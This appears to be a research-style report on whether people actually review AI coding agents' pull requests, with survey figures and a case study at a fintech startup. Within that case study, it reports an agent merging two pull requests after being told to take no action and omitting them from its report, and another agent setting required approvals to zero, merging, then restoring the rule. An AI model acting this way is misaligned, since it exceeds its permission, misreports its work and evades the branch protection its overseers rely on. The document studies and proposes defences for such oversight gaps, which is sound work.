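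In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) examined 4,762 closed agent pull requests that had no comments, from popular Python projects in AIDev. Codex wrote 4,557 of them. The researchers ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after the change, and the number of security alerts stayed the same in 98.5% of cases. Results were similar for merged and rejected pull requests.

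That is mildly reassuring about ordinary Codex changes in 2025. But the total also stays the same when a pull request removes one alert and adds another, and the rules were for Python code, so they would not catch a weakened CI script.

### Silent merges in 2026

According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but only about 12% had none by February 2026. The rate for pull requests written by people stayed near 14%. The share of agent-using repositories that merged all of their ag
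 pull requests unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

*Autonomy and trust*, Amplifying's index of public agent activity, has a much higher figure for May and June 2026, when 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. The share ranged from about 13% for Cursor to 67% for Claude Code. A later version of the index put the overall share at 54.5% of 268 pull requests. The samples are small, so each overall share could be off by about six points, and the index is still under development.

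The two sources count different people as reviewers, which could explain much of the conflict:

| Source | Date of the data | Whose review counts | Agent merges without review | People's merges without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soualhi and Suleiman, AIDev | June to July 2025 | Anyone except the author and bots | 79.3% | not given |
| Soualhi and Suleiman, MOSAIC-3M | June to July 2025 | Anyone except the author and bots | 49.0% | not given |
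| Gao and colleagues, developers' accounts | December 2024 to July 2025 | Anyone except the author and bots | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | February 2026 | Any person, including the author | about 12% | about 14% |
| Amplifying | May to June 2026 | Anyone except the author and bots | 44.3% | not given |

If developers now comment more often on pull requests that their own agents wrote, the share with no human review falls, but the share that no second person has reviewed may not. None of the 2026 figures separates deployment changes or other sensitive work by agents from the rest.

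Some companies now deliberately merge pull requests without human review. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company uses a language model to rate each pull request, whoever wrote it, as high or low risk. An agent can approve and merge the low-risk ones. Changes to authentication, payments, security and infrastructure should all be rated high risk, which means a person has to approve them.

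The model rated 92% of security pull requests as high risk, so about one in twelve could have merged with no person involved. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Like the revert rates discussed earlier, those numbers are weak evidence about vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. During the trial, Vercel had to undo one change that had caused an incident. The model had rated it high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

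## Does a recorded approval show that a person examined the change?

An approval on GitHub shows that an account accepted a particular version of a change at a particular time. It doesn't show that a person read the code or even submitted the approval. At one London startup in October 2026, all 263 changes that merged into the main branch under enforced rules had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only such approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account.

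A pull request can have a recorded approval even though nobody read the change. Someone may also have read a change carefully before merging it but left no trace of that on GitHub.

### Four facts behind one approval

Suppose Tomas runs Claude Code on his laptop and lets it use his GitHub login. Dana asks him to review the faulty login check, and an hour later the pull request shows an approval by Tomas and a merge by Dana. The approval could have come about in several ways:

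- Tomas read the diff, decided it was fine and clicked the button.
- His agent read the diff and reported no problems. Tomas read the report but not the code, and told the agent to approve.
- That morning, Tomas had told the agent to approve any pull request whose tests passed. He never heard about this one.

GitHub would store the same record in each case, so the record would not show who read the code, who decided to accept it, or whether Tomas or his agent submitted the approval. When a reviewer works alone, one person does all three, so the approval is reasonable evidence of each. Who merged the change is equally uncertain, because Dana's agent may have done it under her name.

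### Approvals at a fintech startup

Adam Manji, technical lead of the startup Bashi AI, studied this problem in the company's records for *Who Approved This?*. Bashi's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its clients' data, and had to explain how it authorises, tests and approves changes. SOC 2 doesn't require a second person to review each change, but Bashi chose to offer approvals from people other than a change's author as its evidence.

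The engineering team had three people, Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code agents in parallel. Some wrote code, one checked colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's agents all used Manji's login, and the engineers' agents used the engineers' logins.

The study covers the 786 pull requests the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 credited an agent explicitly, and the other 428 came from Manji's account, where agents opened nearly everything.

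To find out who submitted the approvals, Manji searched the saved transcripts of the agents' sessions for approval and merge commands, then matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. A hand check of 15 approvals and 15 merges found one wrong match, a merge that a different agent command carried out. The transcripts go back only to 14 September, but they cover the whole period that the team worked under its approval rule.

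That rule required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing test. Enforcement lapsed at times before 3 October, and the rule never covered every working branch. From 3 October, it held for every merge into the main branch. Manji confirmed this in GitHub's records, which showed an approval and a passing test on the exact version merged for all 263 merges, excluding automated dependency updates.

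| Pull request opened from | Valid approval from | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's account | An engineer's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| An engineer's account | Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | 71 |

The overall figure of 27% combines very different rates for the two directions of review. The engineers' accounts opened 78 of the 263 pull requests, and 71 of those (91%) merged with a valid approval only from Manji's agent. Pull requests from Manji's account always had an engineer's approval, because Manji's own approval could not count.

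In 57 of the 71 cases, there were also signs that an engineer's agent had helped write the pull request. In these cases, one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

### What the 71 approvals don't prove

Manji personally decided on some of those 71 changes and had an agent pass on the decisions, but left others to agents instructed to look for faults. Nobody recorded who decided on which changes, so Manji describes them as "71 approvals whose decider cannot be established".

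There is also no proof that people reviewed the other 192 merges. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to review code.

For a change that went through Manji's account, the two sources together establish only part of what happened:

| Fact | GitHub's record | Agents' transcripts | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the code | Nothing | An agent's own review | What any person read |
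| Who decided to accept it | Nothing | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Who submitted the approval | Manji's account | An agent | Nothing |
| Who merged it | Manji's account | An agent or its script | On whose instruction |

The transcripts show that an agent submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave to the engineers' merged pull requests between 28 September and 16 October. Most went through a script that first confirmed that every automated check had passed. Dana's faulty login check would also have met that condition.

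Merges followed the same pattern. Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges in those weeks, again excluding dependency updates. Agents had issued or arranged at least 310 of them.

An agent can also merge something that the account's owner never wanted merged. On 19 August, Manji started an agent to do research and told it to take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The agent left the merges out of its final report, and the team found out about them from a routine query. Anyone who took the account name as proof of a decision would have wrongly concluded that Manji had decided to merge both.

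### How much the engineers read

GitHub's records couldn't show how the engineers reviewed code, so Manji asked them. Each answered five questions privately, and some of the questions asked how far they agreed with a statement on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement, in short | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests | 3 | 4 |
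| Reviewing them takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
| I know when an agent prepared a pull request opened from someone else's account | 2 | 3 |

The first engineer wrote, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." This engineer's review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer reads their findings and the text to be posted, then decides whether to approve. The engineer relies on agents and CI to read line by line, check test results and confirm that an agent has applied earlier suggestions. The engineer described the effort as moving "away from reading code and more towards decisions".

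This kind of approval involves a person, but that person examines mainly what the agent found. If the agent overlooked the missing password check in Dana's change, its report would contain nothing for Tomas to question.

The second engineer reads more of the code, and pays particular attention to the tests that agents write and to needless complexity.

The volume of work makes these answers plausible. The two engineers' accounts recorded 259 approvals in less than three weeks, with a median of 6.5 a day on days when a reviewer approved anything. Manji's example of a typical agent-assisted pull request has 922 changed lines. Six or seven pull requests of that size would total about 6,000 lines a day, though some of the approvals were for automated dependency updates, which are usually small.

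Both engineers said review mattered when they compared a change with something outside the diff. The first ran an agent's new test five times and saw it fail three times, even though CI had passed. The team fixed the problem before merging. The second gave the example of trying boundary values, the largest and smallest inputs a program should accept. To catch the flaw in Dana's login check, Tomas would need to do something similar, such as trying a made-up password on a single sign-on account.

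Both engineers also described reviews that added little. The second mentioned reading only the diff, "like a model would", and the first mentioned repeat approvals of unchanged code. GitHub was set to cancel an approval whenever a new commit arrived, and it did so 106 times on 84 of the 332 pull requests. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. The first engineer said that approving again after an update that left the diff unchanged took "close to zero effort". On such a pull request, the reviewer may therefore have examined the change before giving the approval that was cancelled, then given the surviving one with a quick click.

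Written comments are no more reliable as a sign of effort. On 14 October, one of the engineers approved eight pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer may have studied all eight beforehand, or agents may have drafted the reviews, but the record doesn't show which.

A recorded approval can even leave out the reviewer's objection. The first engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and both changes were merged without the fix.

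### What one small company can show

Manji's study shows that a repository can satisfy a two-person rule on every merge and still contain no evidence that a second person looked at the changes. One clear case is enough to show this because the weakness is in what GitHub records, not in anything peculiar to the company. Manji is also less likely to have exaggerated the finding because it is awkward for a business about to face an audit.

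The study can't show how common the practice is, because the 27% comes from two weeks at a company with three engineers, where one person directed an unusually large number of agents. A larger company might forbid agents from using a manager's login, or might have the same problem without knowing it. The study also doesn't separate security-sensitive changes from others, so it's unclear whether the agents approved changes to login code or mostly to page layouts.

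Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The engineers were describing their work to their own manager, who might have preferred to hear that they read everything, so they may have read less than their answers suggest. No auditor has yet examined the evidence, though Manji expects that one would attribute the 71 approvals to the technical lead.

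### AI approvals that count

GitHub introduced a feature in September 2026 that lets Copilot approve changes. It is off by default and still in public preview. When a project turns it on, Copilot's approval satisfies the approval rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's documentation. Administrators can limit the feature to certain file paths, so a company could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to login code. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, and can also cancel a person's.

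The same documentation advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, but the approval rule doesn't enforce this. If a project requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, a change can merge without human review.

Copilot also doesn't review some files that matter for security, including dependency files such as `package.json`. In the earlier example, Copilot could comment on the code for the timesheet export without having examined the line that adds `sheet-export`. An approval applies to the whole pull request, so someone reading the record could easily assume that this line had been reviewed too.

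Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review. A pull request that edits those instructions therefore changes how Copilot reviews it, much as editing a CI script changes the tests that a pull request has to pass.

GitHub is stricter with the person who requested the work, and wouldn't count Dana's own approval of Copilot's pull request. Since August 2026, Copilot's reviewer has also been able to automatically review pull requests by bots, including those by Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). The documentation on Copilot approvals lists no exception for that agent's work. If there is none, a project could discount Dana's approval because she is too close to the task and then accept one from another part of Copilot.

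The rule about requesters also depends on GitHub being able to identify who made the request. It can do this for Copilot, which has its own account, but it couldn't if Dana's agent submitted an approval through Tomas's login.

Copilot's approvals at least appear under its own bot account. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November that other software can identify Copilot's output through GitHub's API. Researchers can therefore exclude Copilot's approvals from a count of human reviews. GitHub's records alone are not enough to do the same for the 71 approvals at Bashi AI.

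### Review at Anthropic's volume

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, changed its public position on AI approvals in 2026. In March, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced an AI reviewer that the company already ran on nearly every internal pull request. The reviewer would not approve changes, because "that's still a human call". The share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool.

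One of the company's examples resembles Dana's pull request. The AI reviewer warned that a routine-looking one-line edit would break authentication for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. This is one success that Anthropic chose to publicise for a product it sells, but it shows why a company might trust such a tool with security-sensitive code.

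By July, the Claude Code team was relying on AI review alone for some changes. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu said that people still reviewed every critical change to the product's core, but the AI did the whole review for its "outer layers". People had reviewed everything at first, and the team dropped human review for particular files once the AI seemed to catch every problem in them.

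*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a more formal system in October. Claude reviews each pull request for bugs and separately for security, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, though some parts of the code always require a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, "who can be the author", so it intends most changes to merge without a second human reader.

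Wang reports that merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled between June and September, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This suggests ordinary quality didn't collapse, but like the revert rates discussed earlier, it is weaker evidence about security.

The growing number of changes creates pressure to have people read less of the code. Anthropic (2026) reports that merged changes in its main internal repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September. The September figure may describe the busiest days, since Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Even at 17,000 a day, reading every change closely would require an enormous staff of reviewers.

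Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company reserves human review for regulated or critical code, and that some entire codebases have strict human approval processes. The company logs each automated approval with the reasons for it, and people examine a sample weighted toward riskier changes. Clinton doesn't say how large the sample is or how often people find a bad approval in it, so outsiders can't judge how well this check works.

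Smaller companies are making similar choices, as Vercel's automatic merges show. *Review is the bottleneck now* explains how Rewind, a software company, let AI approve pull requests, and cites Intercom, which makes customer-service software, as a model. Intercom approves more than 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. It defends this by noting that all its past outages followed changes that a person had approved. This proves that human review is fallible, but not that AI review is safer, because if people had to approve every change in those years, every outage would have followed a human approval however good the reviewers were.

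These are the companies' own accounts, and several of the companies sell AI coding tools. They are good evidence that some well-known firms now let software approve changes, but they don't show what share of firms do. In a course, Anthropic warns customers that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough to keep author and approver separate, because GitHub can count a bot's approval.

### What studies of approvals have counted

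In most research on agents' pull requests, whether a review counts as human depends on the account that posted it. Soualhi and Suleiman's definition of a silent merge would give a rate of zero for the 263 merges at Bashi AI, because each had a formal review from a colleague's account. Yet for 71 of them, nothing shows that a colleague read the change.

Nobody has measured how often agents submitted reviews through people's accounts in 2025, when most of the field data were collected. Such reviews could make published rates of human review too high, while reading that left no comment makes them too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

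*Collaborator or Assistant?*, which classified 29,585 agent pull requests from public repositories, had already noted that logs record who carried out a merge but not who decided on it. Manji's transcripts show that approvals have the same gap, and researchers and auditors rely on approvals more than merges as evidence of a second opinion.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that agents' pull requests appear to receive either more or less independent review than people's, depending only on whether a study counts the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer or as the author.

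This uncertainty also makes trends hard to interpret. The same study found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human rate by early 2026. People may have started reviewing agents' work more often, but some of the fall could also come from agents posting reviews under their users' names. The published data can't separate the two explanations. The study also cites Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Oversight would appear to grow if only approvals were counted, but Yu and colleagues interpret the change as weakening oversight.

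Approval counts still show whether a project's rules required a second account to accept the final version, and whether one did. GitHub's records can support describing these as "approvals from accounts other than the author's". To call them "human review", researchers would need other evidence, such as session transcripts or reviewers' descriptions of what they read.

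## What would make human review of these changes more reliable?

No published trial seems to have tested whether any common remedy helps people catch more security flaws in agents' pull requests. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on human-written code, where a one-sentence request to look for security problems made reviewers far more likely to find them. An automatic check on package versions also did well in an autumn 2026 trial, though it corrects the agent before human review. There is some field data on rules about who reviews which files, mostly from before coding agents. Researchers and practitioners also recommend separate accounts for agents, smaller pull requests and blocks on automatic merging, but nobody has published a test of these.

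### Named approvers for sensitive files

A path rule requires approval from particular people when certain files change. Each line of a code-owners file pairs a file pattern with the people or teams responsible, and GitHub requests their review whenever a matching file changes. Administrators can require a code owner's approval and, since February 2026, several approvals from a chosen team. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two approvals from the security team for any change to authentication files.

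Mandatory path rules address silent merges by requiring a second account to approve a sensitive change before it goes in. Because the rules are based on file names, they would also send Dana's login fix to the right person, even though its title mentions only a crash.

Soualhi and Suleiman recommend such rules for CI scripts and server settings. They also recommend turning off automatic merging for pull requests that change these scripts or settings. They write that this "neutralizes the risk" of unverified changes, but did not test whether it does.

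*Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) studied the effect of adopting code-owners files, using 844,492 pull requests from 222 popular repositories, up to October 2024. In the year after adoption, the owners named in these files did 26% more review work per pull request than in the year before. But total human review per pull request rose by only about 2%, because other people did less.

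That could still help if the owners know the code best, but 79% of them were not among their project's 100 most frequent committers. The lists can also become outdated. The researchers looked up the activity of ten such owners for 2022 to 2024 and found that three had no commits, pull requests or reviews.

Lulla and colleagues also examined one recently merged pull request from each of 162 repositories, choosing ones that changed an owned file. A named owner had reviewed, approved or merged only about 40% of these. The study did not separate projects that required an owner's approval from those that only requested a review, so it provides little evidence about how well requiring approval works.

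### Approvals that agents can't give

An agent using Tomas's login could satisfy a rule that requires Tomas's approval, just as agents at Bashi AI approved changes through the technical lead's account. Other companies probably face the same risk. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers run agents with the developer's full permissions and little oversight.

*Who Approved This?* proposes giving each agent its own account. That is not enough by itself, because on GitHub an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. The code-owners file therefore has to list only people, and branch protection has to require approval from one of them. Agents can then comment, but their approvals do not satisfy the rule. The paper also recommends that the latest commit be approved from a different account than the one that pushed it.

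Only people should hold a login that can change branch protection, the settings that enforce these rules. On 29 September, an agent at Bashi AI ran a script that set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Administrators can also limit which people, teams and apps may dismiss a review, as GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) explains.

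These proposals are untested. Three days after the study period ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account. The proposals' main drawback is that people would have to submit every required approval themselves. At Bashi, people would have had to submit 71 more approvals in two weeks.

### Scanning before review

A scanner can check things that a diff does not show, such as whether a package version is out of date. Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that looks up the latest release in the package registry when an agent is about to add a package. If the agent has chosen an older version or a package that does not exist, YUL blocks the edit and shows the agent what to fix.

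In a trial by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tried to add an outdated version in 42 runs, and YUL got it to the latest release in 39. OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried to add one in 54 runs, and YUL got it to the latest release in 52. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, suggests instructing agents to prefer the latest stable release, but Sharma and colleagues point out that an agent can ignore an instruction.

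The trial measured whether versions were current, not whether they were safe. The newest release may contain an unreported flaw, and occasionally an attacker has published the release itself. A project also needs to check versions against published advisories at merge time, since YUL works only where a developer has installed it.

Secret scanning works best before a commit leaves the developer's computer, because a password that reaches GitHub stays in the commit history. If a later scan finds one, the team can still revoke it.

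The before-and-after scan by Rabbi and colleagues gives an idea of the extra work involved in checking for insecure code patterns. The median flagged pull request had three new alerts, but one had 109.

People who see too many false alerts may start to ignore all alerts. A project could block merges only for findings that are easy to confirm, such as a working password or a version with a published vulnerability, and show the rest as comments. No study cited here tested this approach, and it would not catch Dana's login check.

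### One purpose per pull request

A reviewer who has to judge a login fix, a package update and a new test script together can easily give one of them too little attention. Chromium OS reviewers were more likely to miss a security flaw when a change spanned more directories. That finding is a correlation from human-written code, and nobody seems to have tested whether splitting agents' pull requests improves detection.

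Splitting a change creates more pull requests to approve, and some depend on others. Developers often stack them, so that each pull request builds on the branch of the one below it. A Bashi engineer approved a stack of eight pull requests within ten minutes, and an agent then merged the upper seven into the branches below them in 58 seconds. Six of those approvals no longer matched the code being merged, but branch protection did not cover the target branches, so it did not block the merges.

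The engineer still had to give the combined change a fresh approval before it reached the main branch, and by then it had 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. Small pull requests help most when each one reaches the main branch separately.

### Asking reviewers to think about security

In Braz and colleagues' experiment, adding a checklist to a one-sentence request to reviewers had no significant benefit. A project could therefore have a bot post a short request, such as "Look for ways to log in without a valid password," whenever a pull request changes a sensitive file.

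This request takes almost no effort to make, but it is untested in daily work. The participants saw it once, and a developer who sees it on every pull request may stop noticing it.

A written threat model might give reviewers some of the knowledge that a pull request can't. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) suggest building one around four questions: what the project is making, how someone could break it, what the team will do about that, and how well the team did. At Dana's company, the document could record that single sign-on accounts have no stored password, which Tomas could not learn from the diff.

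### Testing against something outside the diff

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an independent statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. A person who reads only the diff runs the same risk. For the login form, the statement might be "Nobody can use this form to enter an account that has no password." A reviewer can then try to break that rule. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered most when they compared the code with something outside it in this way.

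There is better evidence that extra tests find faults existing tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) counted results for agent patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Of the 14,446 patches that passed the original tests, stronger tests written by other researchers rejected 2,682 (19%). These were general programming tasks, so the figure does not show how many vulnerabilities extra tests would catch.

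Extra tests can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues examined 60 of the rejected patches and judged 8 acceptable. In seven cases, the test required a detail that the issue had not specified, and in the eighth, the test was broken. Someone also has to write and maintain the tests and provide a realistic environment to run them in.

### Routing one pull request

Suppose Copilot opens a pull request titled "Fix login crash and get tests passing". It contains the faulty login check, upgrades `sheet-export` from version 2.3.1 to 2.4.0, and changes the test workflow to skip the login tests.

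The company requires Ruth to approve changes to login code and Tomas to approve changes to dependencies and CI scripts. Copilot's approvals do not count for any of these files, and automatic merging is off. A scan finds no secrets, but it blocks the package update because version 2.4.0 has a published vulnerability that is fixed only in version 3.0.0. Dana asks Copilot to split the work into three pull requests.

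| Change | Required approver | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test workflow | Tomas | Reads the script before letting it run | Rejects it because it skips the login tests |
| Package version | Tomas | Checks the advisory and tries the spreadsheet export | Approves version 3.0.0 after Copilot adapts the export code |
| Login check | Ruth | Tries a made-up password on a single sign-on account | Gets in, and requests changes |

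Tomas reads the workflow first, since merging it would stop the login tests from running on the other two pull requests. The default wait on Copilot's pull requests lets him do this before the script runs, but it also delays test results, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

Ruth works on a test copy of the site, which has the service the login tests need. The bot's request has reminded her to look for ways around the password. After Copilot corrects the condition, its new commit cancels any earlier approval. Ruth repeats her test, adds it to the project's permanent tests and approves the final version from an account that no agent can use.

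These rules turn one pull request into three and require two reviewers and a test environment.

### Delay, habit and unlisted files

Waiting for a named person can take days, as the two-day median for reviewed deployment changes in AIDev suggests. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening to merging rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the team began working under its approval rule. The team also changed its tests, started merging pull requests one at a time and worked through a backlog in those weeks, so the effect of the rule alone is unknown. Requiring approval only for a short list of sensitive files limits the delay, and naming a small team instead of one person lets work continue when someone is on holiday.

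A rule can require someone to approve a change, but it can't ensure that they read it rather than approve it out of habit. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that agents' clean-looking code is easy to approve and "that ease of approval is exactly the problem". Reviewers could write down what they tested and what happened, for example that they tried a made-up password on a single sign-on account and it was refused. An agent can write such a note too, so it is weak evidence unless someone can repeat the test. *Who Approved This?* also suggests asking reviewers from time to time what they read and what they leave to tools. Neither idea has been tested in a published trial.

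No list covers every file that can affect security. In an earlier version of Dana's story, an error report logged employees' passwords, and few teams would have put that report on their list.

A project can require a named approver by default and exempt only files it has marked as low-risk, such as documentation. Nearly two-thirds of the code-owners files that Lulla and colleagues studied already contain a pattern that covers the whole project. But broad coverage gives owners many more pull requests without making them noticeably more diligent about each one, so they are more likely to approve by habit. A language model that judges each change by its content, as Vercel's does, might catch some cases that the file lists don't cover, though Vercel's model did not rate every security change as high risk.

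Applying the rules only to agents would leave another gap, since nobody can be sure of recognising AI-written code.

### Can AI reviewers fill the gaps?

An AI reviewer can read every change, including those that no path rule covers. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could run code and write their own tests.

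Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate of any combination of model and effort. Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, went from 78% to 51%. False alarms were less common, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches (9%). The Opus reviews cost about nine US cents each on average.

These figures support using AI review as a cheap extra check, but not as the only one. They may not apply to vulnerabilities, because the models were instructed not to reject a patch over security remarks. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may have checked behaviour that the issue didn't require, so some acceptances may have been reasonable.

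An AI reviewer may also miss the same flaws as the coding agent that wrote the change. If two reviewers each miss 40% of flaws, 16% get past both when their misses are independent, but 40% do when they miss the same ones, so the second review catches nothing new. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that models from the same family are closer to the second case.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared same-model and cross-model review on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but not run it.

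| Author | Failed at first | Reviewer | Repaired | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired many of its own mistakes but broke more of Opus's solutions than it repaired, so a different model was not always a better reviewer. These results come from contest problems, which are a poor substitute for vulnerabilities. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a more relevant experiment that would plant security flaws in realistic pull requests and compare reviewers from the same, related and independent models.

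### What published standards ask

Aniszczyk and colleagues wrote their guide for OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure projects. They advise maintainers to publish a security policy, rules for AI-assisted contributions and a threat model, and to give people and tools only the access they need. OpenSSF's separate guide to writing instructions for AI coding assistants recommends having the assistant criticise and improve its own output, according to The Stack.

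*Who Approved This?* explains that SOC 2's change-management criterion, CC8.1, calls for an organisation to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but does not prescribe two-person review. A company chooses its own controls and must show an auditor evidence that it followed them. Manji expects an auditor to distinguish between a missing approval and one given after an emergency change under a recorded procedure.

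SLSA's *Source*, part of an OpenSSF framework for securing how organisations produce software, has the clearest requirement for two-person review. At Level 4, the highest level, two "trusted persons" must agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch before it is merged. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised, so an AI approval does not count. *Source* recommends but does not require that reviews cover security-relevant properties.

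SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, from two-person review. The robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. A coding agent that carries out whatever task a developer gives it seems a poor fit for this exemption.

For other changes, the two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If Dana counts as the uploader of Copilot's login fix because she requested it, Ruth's approval is enough. If Copilot counts as the uploader, a second person also has to review the change.
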